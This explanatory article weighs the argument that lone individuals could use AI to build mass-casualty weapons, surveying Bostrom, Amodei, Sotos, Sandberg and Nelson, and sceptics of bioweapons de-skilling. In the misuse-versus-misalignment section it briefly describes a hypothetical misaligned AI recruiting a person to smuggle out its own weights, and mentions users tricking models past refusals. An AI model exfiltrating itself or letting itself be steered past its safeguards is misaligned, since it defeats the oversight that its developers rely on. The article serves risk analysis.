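# Individuals who would use AI to build the most destructive weapons they can

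## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence means using an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by making a weapon that could kill thousands or millions of people. A state or a would-be dictator could do this. A narrower worry is about private individuals, acting alone or with a few others. Most writers on the subject think that if anyone could ask an AI system for the most destructive weapon possible, someone would, but they disagree about what would follow.

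The AI in this worry need not rebel or deceive anyone. It follows instructions, and the instructions are terrible. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out several versions of the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). In one version, some technology may let small groups destroy on a huge scale without giving everyone else a matching defence, and advanced AI may be that technology or may produce it. Another version is about labour. Large projects have always needed many workers, which held back projects that most people would refuse to join, and AI may remove the need for the workers. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

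1. Some people want mass destruction, or would risk it for the sake of something else.
2. Some of these people would ask an AI system for help.
3. The AI system could give them help that matters.
4. At least one attempt would get past every safeguard and defence.
5. One success could be catastrophic.

Hardly anyone denies that people with such wishes exist. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, are sceptical of the overall danger, but think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. Most doubts about the second premise concern access to capable AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Catastrophic AI misuse*, expects large companies and powerful governments to control the AI systems that can invent new weapons, and thinks terrorists are less likely to get hold of them. It accepts that terrorists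 might steal a model, trick one into helping, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

Opinion is more evenly divided on whether AI's help would matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites specialists who argue that getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures are still serious challenges for novices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement, issued by an international group of experts in London in April 2026, which warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify and that it is even harder to know whether AI is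 reducing them, which is a problem for both views.

AI developers would naturally dispute the fourth premise, since their plans depend on stopping attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to do this. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits dangerous abilities to vetted users, protects the model from theft, and uses AI to strengthen society's defences in case those measures fail. The stated aim is to reduce the risk to an adequate level, which falls short of stopping every attempt, and the argument requires only one to get past the safeguards.

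The fifth and last premise has the most determined critics. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted statistical curves to the death tolls of past terrorist attacks and got "astronomically low" yearly odds that one would end humanity. This method assumes that future attackers will have roughly the same means as past ones, which believers in the argument deny. Both criticisms also concern extinction or the collapse of civilisation. An attack that killed a million people would cause neither, but few would hesitate to call it a catastrophe. Someone can therefore reject the premise for extinction and accept it for mass death, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different outcomes in mind.

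The argument also leaves open how large the danger is. AI Impacts raises this objection to its own versions of the argument, which give reasons to think that AI raises the chance of disaster but not by how much. It also notes that many other technologies speed up progress. The size of the danger depends heavily on how the premises combine. Very rare motives matter little while only a few specialists have the means to act on them. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023), part of a series critical of such warnings, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger.

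### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes with an AI system, either intentionally or by knowingly taking the risk, as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison because a user asked. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not want it to have, as when a system that runs a laboratory secretly pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by adversary: the user in misuse, and the AI in misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes much the same distinction, and puts harms that emerge from many systems interacting into a separate class of systemic risks.

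Real cases can combine misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of its own parameters. Developers and users may also want different things. A model that refuses to help with a weapon disobeys its user and obeys its developer. If a user tricks the same model into helping, it acts against the developer's wishes, but this is still misuse because the harmful goal is the user's.

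The distinction matters because an AI that reliably does what people ask would solve misalignment but not misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He points out that if this country merely follows instructions, it is "a country of mercenaries", and terrorists could hire some of them. Michael Nielsen goes further in his essay *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would confer, whether or not it escapes control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, hold that both dangers are severe and that efforts against one can worsen the other. How to rank the two dangers remains in dispute.

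### Malicious and reckless people

A malicious actor is a person who wants the harm itself. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe several ways someone might come to want it. Personal trauma or extreme depression can grow into hatred of people in general and a wish for murder-suicide on the largest scale. A person with severe mental illness may have delusions of being commanded to end the world. Others want it because of an internally consistent belief system in which a purer world will rise from the ruins of this one, or the human species is a disease of the planet. The two also mention the doctrine that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering, though they know of no violent group that has adopted it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

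A reckless actor wants the device, the knowledge or the attention, and accepts the danger to others. Someone who builds a radioactive device at home to find out whether it can be done may have no wish to poison the neighbours. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats recklessness as potentially just as dangerous as malice. It gives the example of a research team that publishes an AI system with biological abilities in the hope of saving lives, and so makes it available to people who want weapons. The team is a reckless supplier and the home builder is a reckless user, and neither intends the harm. This makes misuse harder to prevent, because a filter that checks for hostile intent may find none in a reckless person's request.

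### Individuals, groups and states

Some accounts of misuse cover far more than lone attackers. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, counts as misuse any existential risk that comes from human decisions about AI rather than from an AI acting against its operators, and judges war the biggest threat under that definition. Amodei separates "misuse for destruction", by people such as terrorists, from "misuse for seizing power", by a dictator or a rogue company. The five premises concern destruction by individuals and small groups. A government could lose territory and people if its victims retaliate, and someone who wants to rule the world needs it to survive. These considerations may not deter a person who expects to die in the attack.

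Kallenborn and Ackerman think it is currently much harder for one person to do existential harm than for even a small group. But a group can work together only if its members share a goal or at least go along with it, and few ideologies can persuade a whole group to kill everyone. The people most likely to want this are therefore short of helpers. That shortage has been a real protection, and AI labour could weaken it.

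### What one person could do with each kind of weapon

Specialists group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN weapons. For a lone attacker they have little in common.

A nuclear bomb does enormous damage at once, but it is the hardest of these weapons for private individuals to obtain. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that a bomb in New York would be a catastrophe for the city but would not threaten humanity, and that terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough bombs to do so. They would have to provoke a war between states that already have nuclear arsenals. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would contaminate a limited area, and the fear and cleanup costs could well do more harm than the direct injuries.

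Chemical weapons poison only the people they reach, so the number of casualties depends on how much of the chemical an attacker can make and how well he can spread it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to set off an apocalyptic war, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands, far short of the apocalypse the cult intended.

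Cyberattacks harm people through the systems they depend on, such as hospitals and power grids. 80,000 Hours thinks that even the most damaging cyberattacks would not come close to causing extinction, but that one could lead to something worse, for example by giving a group the information it needs for a biological weapon. Martin nevertheless considers cyberattacks and biological weapons the two most worrying kinds of weapon in the near term. Both depend heavily on software, can do great damage, and are becoming easier to acquire.

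Some biological weapons harm only the people the attacker exposes, so their toll is limited in the same way as a poison's. Others are contagious and spread by themselves. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection, with no further action by the attacker. The only other weapon in the comparison that spreads by itself is self-copying computer code, which infects machines rather than bodies. With the rest, an attacker who wants to do ten times the harm must generally make or deliver much more. People debating what one person could do keep returning to biology because a contagious disease can multiply the harm without more effort from the attacker. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about".

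An outbreak shrinks if immunity, isolation or treatment brings the average number of new infections per case below one. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that natural obstacles and human responses make it hard for any disease to wipe out humanity, even though contagious agents have no upper limit to their spread "at least at first glance". They think traditional microbiology is unlikely to produce a disease that could overcome these obstacles, but worry that modern biotechnology might. Some experts call that threat overblown, while others are close to certain that it will arrive.

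### Advice, design and action

AI can advise a person who is attempting to build a weapon by answering questions, explaining, correcting mistakes and suggesting what to do next. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more likely the person is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than with the other help available, such as a search engine. Information that anyone can already find adds little uplift by itself. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI lets novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches do, and can offer tailored help in real time through video and audio. It can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. The person still has to do the buying, making and handling.

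A second use is to design something new. Models trained on biological and chemical data can propose molecules, proteins and even whole viruses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model that generated a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. Such designs often fail, and somebody has to test them in a laboratory, so they first benefit people who already have training. Design matters to the argument for a different reason than advice does, because it could make a single successful attack more harmful. It could also yield weapons that nobody has yet thought of. 80,000 Hours notes that physicists first conceived of nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

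AI can also carry out steps itself as an agent, a system that takes a goal and works towards it through a series of actions. This has gone furthest in computer crime. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. In the sciences, agents can already search the literature, run design software and operate some laboratory equipment. The powerful AI that Amodei expects would also order materials and direct experiments, working for days or weeks without supervision. Such an agent would do some of the work for which an attacker once needed accomplices, who can lose their nerve or go to the police.

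Agents also make the distinction between expert and novice less clear, because someone who could never run a biological design program can ask an agent in plain English to run it. It is uncertain how much this helps novices, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or gives unskilled ones new abilities. If AI mainly helps skilled attackers, the people to worry about are a small number of trained specialists, very few of whom would want mass death, but far more people could act on such a wish if AI gives the unskilled those abilities.

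## The case that one willing person is enough

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this view to a wide readership in April 2000 with the magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wrote that building a nuclear weapon had required protected information and raw materials that hardly anyone could get, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to be large. But he expected that people could abuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics without large facilities or rare materials. He thought these technologies would extend the destructive power of nation states to private individuals, which he called "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

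Amodei read the essay when it came out and quotes this passage in his own. He thinks Joy was too pessimistic, particularly in wanting humanity to give up whole areas of technology. But he agrees that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that lone individuals have posed a limited danger because so few have had the ability.

Joy's passage describes what individuals would be able to do, but it doesn't show that anyone would do it. The best-known argument that someone would is Bostrom's.

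### A world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

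Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Later research showed that a bomb takes kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making either is hard and costly. Bostrom supposes that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

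In this imaginary history, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. He can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret further. If the government closes every physics department, the dismissed physicists will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. The authorities could try to confiscate all the country's glass, metal and batteries, but they would never find everything. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what would happen destroy one city after another. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic version, order collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

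The people in this story are no more wicked than people in real history, and they have the same mix of motives. Their world is ruined, while ours has so far had only two cities bombed with nuclear weapons, only because the weapon is easier to make in theirs. Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

The hypothesis in his title generalises from this case. If technological development continues, he proposes, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

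- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and so no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate, above all when they believe their security is at stake.
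- People have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, Type-1 is the one that concerns private individuals. It exists when some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to cause devastation. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis can therefore be true even if no individual could ever cause human extinction.

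Ease and destructiveness can make up for each other in this definition. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive in that world, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years. With the bombs, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city, and Bostrom expects that hundreds would if it were easy enough. One willing person is literally enough only with the biological agent, or with any other weapon that needs just one successful use.

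He expects volunteers because there are so many people. A randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do this, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity, so among billions of people somebody almost certainly would. For any action, however immoral or self-defeating, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". After one attack, everyone would also know that such a thing was possible.

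Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. He also thinks that much stronger policing and global governance could protect a vulnerable world.

### Motive and ability in the same person

In Bostrom's example, a discovery makes a terrible weapon easy to build. Amodei's argument, published in January 2026, applies even if the weapon remains as hard to build as before, because an AI can supply the skill to a person who wants to build it.

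Amodei argues that the ability to kill great numbers of people and the motive to do it may currently be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Only pure malice, an intense grievance or instability would make such a person want to kill on that scale for no benefit. The disturbed loner who does want to kill lacks the discipline and training. Amodei names the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions, but they became huge stories because they were so unusual. An AI system that could guide anyone through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would break the correlation by giving the loner a virologist's ability.

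Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that one person in a million is able to cause a catastrophe and one in a million wants to, or about 8,000 people of each kind worldwide. If the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.008, so the chance that even one such person exists would be less than 1%. A negative correlation would make it lower still. Now suppose AI gives the ability to one in a hundred of those who have the motive. The number of people with both rises to 80, even though no more people want to cause a catastrophe than before.

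Research has found that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against the correlation. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed at it must be skilled, even if most people who want to carry it out are not. He predicts that if such attacks no longer took skill, many less able people would attempt them, as already happens with crimes that need little ability, such as school shootings. This explains why people who carried out difficult attacks were well educated, but it would not explain a high level of education among terrorists who used guns and simple bombs.

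Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that dangerous people may not want to use AI this way even if they could. A contagious disease might well infect the attacker. It does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and preparing it could take months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, similarly asks why such a person would not simply buy a rifle.

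Amodei answers that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on", because the motive for mass killing "only has to materialize once". Violent people copy one another, and their preferred methods change for reasons other than technology. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in later decades. Ideological terrorists can also be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were.

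He thinks the total risk "across millions of people and a few years of time" amounts to a serious chance of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions or more. He says he would bet against an attack happening the instant one becomes widely possible. On this account, a first year without an attack after the release of a dangerous model would be only weak evidence that the danger was small.

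### The probability of at least one success

Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quotes an immunologist who warns, "All it will take is one screw-up." Simple algebra is enough to work out how likely such a mistake is.

Let N be the number of willing people in a given year, and let p be the chance that any one of them succeeds in that year. The value of p has to cover everything that could go wrong for them, including losing heart, failing to get help from the AI system, making a mistake in the work and being arrested. One person fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one person's result has no bearing on another's, the probability that all N people fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is the remainder:

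1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of the 80 people in the example above has a 1 per cent chance of success in a year, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore about 55 per cent a year.

If p is 0.01 per cent, or one in ten thousand, the probability of a success falls to about 0.8 per cent a year. Over thirty years, if there are always 80 willing people, they have 2,400 yearly chances, and the probability of at least one success reaches about 21 per cent. The table gives the thirty-year probability for other values of N and p.

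| Willing people at any time | p = 1% a year | p = 0.01% a year | p = 0.0001% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 91% | 2.4% |

When the risk is small, it depends almost entirely on the number of willing people (N) multiplied by each person's chance of success (p). Eight people who each have a one in ten thousand chance are as dangerous as 800 people who each have a one in a million chance. Reducing the number of willing people tenfold would therefore help as much as reducing each person's chance of success tenfold.

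The table's entries range from two in ten thousand to near certainty, and nobody knows which one describes the real world because nobody has measured N or p. People who want mass death rarely announce it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman's estimate of "at least a handful" would fit both the top and middle rows. The value of p depends on barriers that, according to Transformer, are hard even to identify. AI companies do not know p either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a finding that several of them recently added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not provide an estimate of p.

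There is a little evidence about people who already have the training. In a Swiss project, scientists from more than 30 life science institutes discussed the misuse of their research, and *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that most considered the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. The participants pointed out that many of the necessary tools had existed for years, but research-related misuse had happened on a large scale only once, with the anthrax letters of 2001. If Amodei is right about motive and ability, however, scientists' good record is a poor guide to what other people would do with the same ability.

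### How long a civilisation would last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members could end it. Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and his answer is that they may not last long after developing biotechnology.

In his model, E is the number of individuals, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, whether or not they want to. P is the chance per year that a given one of them does it, for any reason from hatred to incompetence. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). The median survival time, when this probability reaches one half, is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years.

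Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. At that value, for the median survival time to be a thousand years or more, P can be no higher than 0.035 per cent for each leader. He then asks what would happen if some future genetic technique gave the same power to anyone trained in the field. To estimate roughly how many people that might be, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. More than 1.5 million people had written at least one, and almost 180,000 had written five or more.

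He does not claim that all these people could engineer a dangerous organism, and says that far fewer work on artificial organisms. But he thinks a few new inventions could quickly raise E to 10,000. If P were then one in ten million, civilisation would have a median survival time of about 700 years and a 1 per cent chance of ending within the first ten. With a million capable people, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent. Sotos calls this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". If the number of capable people grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

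The counts of authors are real data, but P is a guess, and every result depends on it. The one case the Swiss scientists mentioned, the anthrax letters, allows a very crude check. If 180,000 trained people had worked for twenty years and one of them had misused the research on a large scale, the rate would be one in 3.6 million per person per year, about three times the one in ten million in Sotos's example. This is weak evidence, because one case is compatible with a wide range of rates. The letters were also nothing like an attempt to end civilisation, so the rate for that ought to be lower. But the rate could be much higher among people who got the ability from AI than among scientists.

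Sotos also gives every capable person the same P, which leaves out the kind of person the argument is about. He acknowledges this when he considers someone who learns the technique specifically to end civilisation. That person's P is 1, and the median survival time drops to zero no matter how peaceful everybody else is. He further assumes that the weapon never fails once someone uses it, so a person counts towards E only if he can make it, deliver it and overcome every defence. E in this strict sense may well remain very small.

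In a model J. Cooper published in 2013, which Sotos later generalised, the time humanity has left depends heavily on whether the end means extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Cooper imagined ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills half the population. Sotos reports that humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before extinction. But these inputs imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so civilisation as we know it would collapse almost at once, and only a small number of survivors would be alive for most of the 8,000 years.

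### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Sotos's calculations give every capable party the same chance, but a state laboratory and an angry student are not equally likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether many people with few resources are a greater danger than a few powerful actors.

*Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of steps from intent to a biological event, and an attacker has to pass every one. The chance of passing a step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. In the model, power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The paper still finds that if an event did happen, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly overtake strong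 ones as the likely source.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any given step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. With six steps, a weak actor completes them all one time in a million, so the million weak actors would produce one success on average. The ten strong actors would produce about five. With only three steps, the strong actors would produce about seven successes and the weak ones a thousand.

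AI could have the same effect without removing any steps, by modestly improving the chance of success at each one. If it raised the weak actors' chance at each of the six steps from 10 to 20 per cent, their expected number of successes would rise from one to 64, because their overall chance would double six times.

The argument holds only if AI helps with every step. If AI raised the chance of success to 50 per cent at five of the six steps, but only one weak actor in a million could get past the sixth, the expected number of successes among a million such actors would be about 0.03. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson themselves recognised that one step much harder than the others might invalidate their conclusion about whom to fear most. Whether such a step exists is a practical matter that the model cannot settle.

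In a later TIME article, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argued that work on AI safety has become too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves the threat from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This is consistent with Nelson's model, in which the lone attacker becomes the main danger only once the chain is short or easy enough.

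### When attempts are linked and the odds change

The willing people would face many of the same obstacles. They would try to get help from the same few AI systems, buy from the same suppliers and get stuck at the same difficult steps. The formula treats their chances of success as independent, but if one of them cannot succeed, quite possibly none of them can.

This can reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the weapon is beyond any amateur, even with AI, and a 10 per cent chance that it is feasible. If it is feasible, each of the 80 willing people has a 10 per cent chance of success a year. Averaged over both possibilities, each person's chance is still 1 per cent. But the probability of at least one success in the first year is now about 10 per cent, compared with the 55 per cent the formula gave. After thirty years it is still about 10 per cent, because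 more attempts do not help if the weapon is infeasible.

Sotos says his survival times are a best case, because letting P vary around an average would shorten them. That is correct if P differs from person to person. But if everyone shares the same P and its value is uncertain, the uncertainty makes survival times longer, as the example shows. Much of the uncertainty about AI is of this shared kind, so multiplying a small chance of success by a large number of people can exaggerate the danger.

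Shared obstacles are less reassuring if one can fail for everyone at once. A method of getting past a model's safeguards could spread to everyone who wants it, and an open-weight model with dangerous abilities would be available to all 80 people. If violent people copy each other, as Amodei says, a widely reported attack could also increase N even if it failed. Imitation matters most for weapons that need many successful attacks to cause devastation, because if one success were enough, anyone imitating it would come too late to make a difference.

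The thirty-year figures also assume that p stays the same, but society would presumably react to attempts and AI would presumably improve. With 80 people and a constant p of 0.01 per cent, the probability of a success within thirty years is 21 per cent. If better AI increased p by a tenth every year, that probability would be about 73 per cent. If better defences reduced p by a tenth every year, the probability would never rise above about 8 per cent, even over a longer period. Small differences in the trend therefore matter more than the starting value, and the formula does not predict the trend.

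Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close again once protection becomes affordable. If that took three years, there would be about a 2.4 per cent chance that at least one of the 80 people would succeed in the meantime.

Sotos is doubtful about defences. He argues that there may be a great many possible attacks, each needing its own defence, so closing one vulnerability would leave others open. A defence also has to be in use before it can help. Unless people have been vaccinated in advance, somebody must detect an outbreak, identify the cause, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. Governments must also make the right decisions in time. These arguments apply best to an attack that is catastrophic on the first attempt, since society would have only near misses to learn from. His model ignores near misses, but in practice a failed attack that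 frightened governments could lower p.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom's work, responded to the paper in November 2018 with *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He writes that many people in the technology world believe it is becoming easier for individuals and small groups to do great damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking. He is sceptical, and has "yet to see anyone show a data series displaying such a trend".

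Hanson cites two others in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Two years before his paper with Nelson, Anders Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But for the same money, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

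A reader of the blog replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. A more important reply is that AI labour could replace the support teams and so remove one reason for the flat trend. Hanson and Sandberg wrote in 2018, before any AI system could plausibly do that.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a different reason to distrust the historical record. He argues that people usually find dangerous new weapons only after they understand nature well enough to know where to look. The fact that nobody has yet stumbled on a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple, easily executed and immensely destructive technique, is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Near the end of the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he knew a great deal about explosives. Nielsen also imagines a planet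 where a single fire could spread across the whole surface, but where the air normally prevents fires from starting. Its long history without fires would be no evidence of safety, and its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they had learned a lot of chemistry.

Nielsen shows that our world could be vulnerable even though the past has been safe, but he does not show that it is. He calls the rough opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to discover capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He treats the two views as ends of a range, with many positions in between.

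Hanson also objects to what Bostrom would do about the danger. He worries that policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios will turn out badly, as in the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". Someone who imagines a lone destroyer will want more government, but it is just as easy to imagine extreme scenarios in which a powerful government causes the disaster, and it is hard to weigh one against the other. Bostrom writes almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance, on the ground that people already know them. Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new dangers.

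This complaint is reasonable, and Bostrom partly concedes it by saying that his considerations must be combined with others before they could support any definite policy. But the complaint doesn't show that an attack is any less likely, even if the remedy would be worse than the threat.

The missing data series is the more serious objection, because it casts doubt on the claim that the danger is growing. But if individuals still lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, the damage they do will show no strong trend, whether they are about to gain that ability or never will. Failed attempts are more informative than the death toll because they show how far people got and what stopped them.

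## The case that rare intent and practical obstacles keep the danger small

Most sceptics about catastrophic misuse accept that a few people want mass death, but they argue that wanting it has almost never been enough to achieve it. Their best evidence comes from weapons programmes that had money, staff and government backing and still took years to produce anything.

### Instructions were seldom what was missing

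In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenged the common belief that biological weapons are cheap and easy to make. She teaches biodefence at George Mason University and based the book on archives and on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes.

She thinks analysts took the belief over from nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so experts judge how close a country is to building one by what it can obtain. Biological equipment has many peaceful uses and is sold openly, so by the same reasoning biological weapons would be easy to make. But according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast interview with her, she holds that knowledge is the larger barrier, and that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not readily turn into skill with weapons.

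Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives examples of how long scientists in state programmes took to learn weapons work. When the Soviet Union opened a new virus centre in the 1970s, it recruited leading civilian virologists, who spent about five years learning weapons work even with instructors from another weapons institute. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told Ouagrham-Gormley they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

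Her most striking case is the transfer of an anthrax weapon within the Soviet programme. The institute that designed it sent a production plant in Kazakhstan a sample and some 400 pages of documentation, but the plant's staff tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, and it still took three more years because they had to adapt the process to the new site. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

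The 400 pages left out the tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes several kinds of it. A person may have a knack without noticing it, and can pass it on only by working beside someone for a long time. A team knows things that no single member fully knows, and much of this is lost when the team splits up. An organisation's habits matter too. Someone working alone has only what one person can learn. A secret group can do better, but avoiding detection makes it harder for its members to learn from one another.

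Experts can overlook all this because they already have the knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. She asked him to go through the work step by step. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

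Applying the argument to AI, she says that a beginner cannot recognise a wrong answer from an AI system and lacks the experience to adapt correct written instructions to a particular laboratory. She also complains that most assessments of AI focus on designing or obtaining a dangerous organism and neglect the later steps needed to produce a working weapon. If she is right, AI leaves at least one very hard step in place, which would be enough to keep weak attackers from overtaking strong ones in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* similarly argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so a tool that finds them faster removes little of the difficulty.

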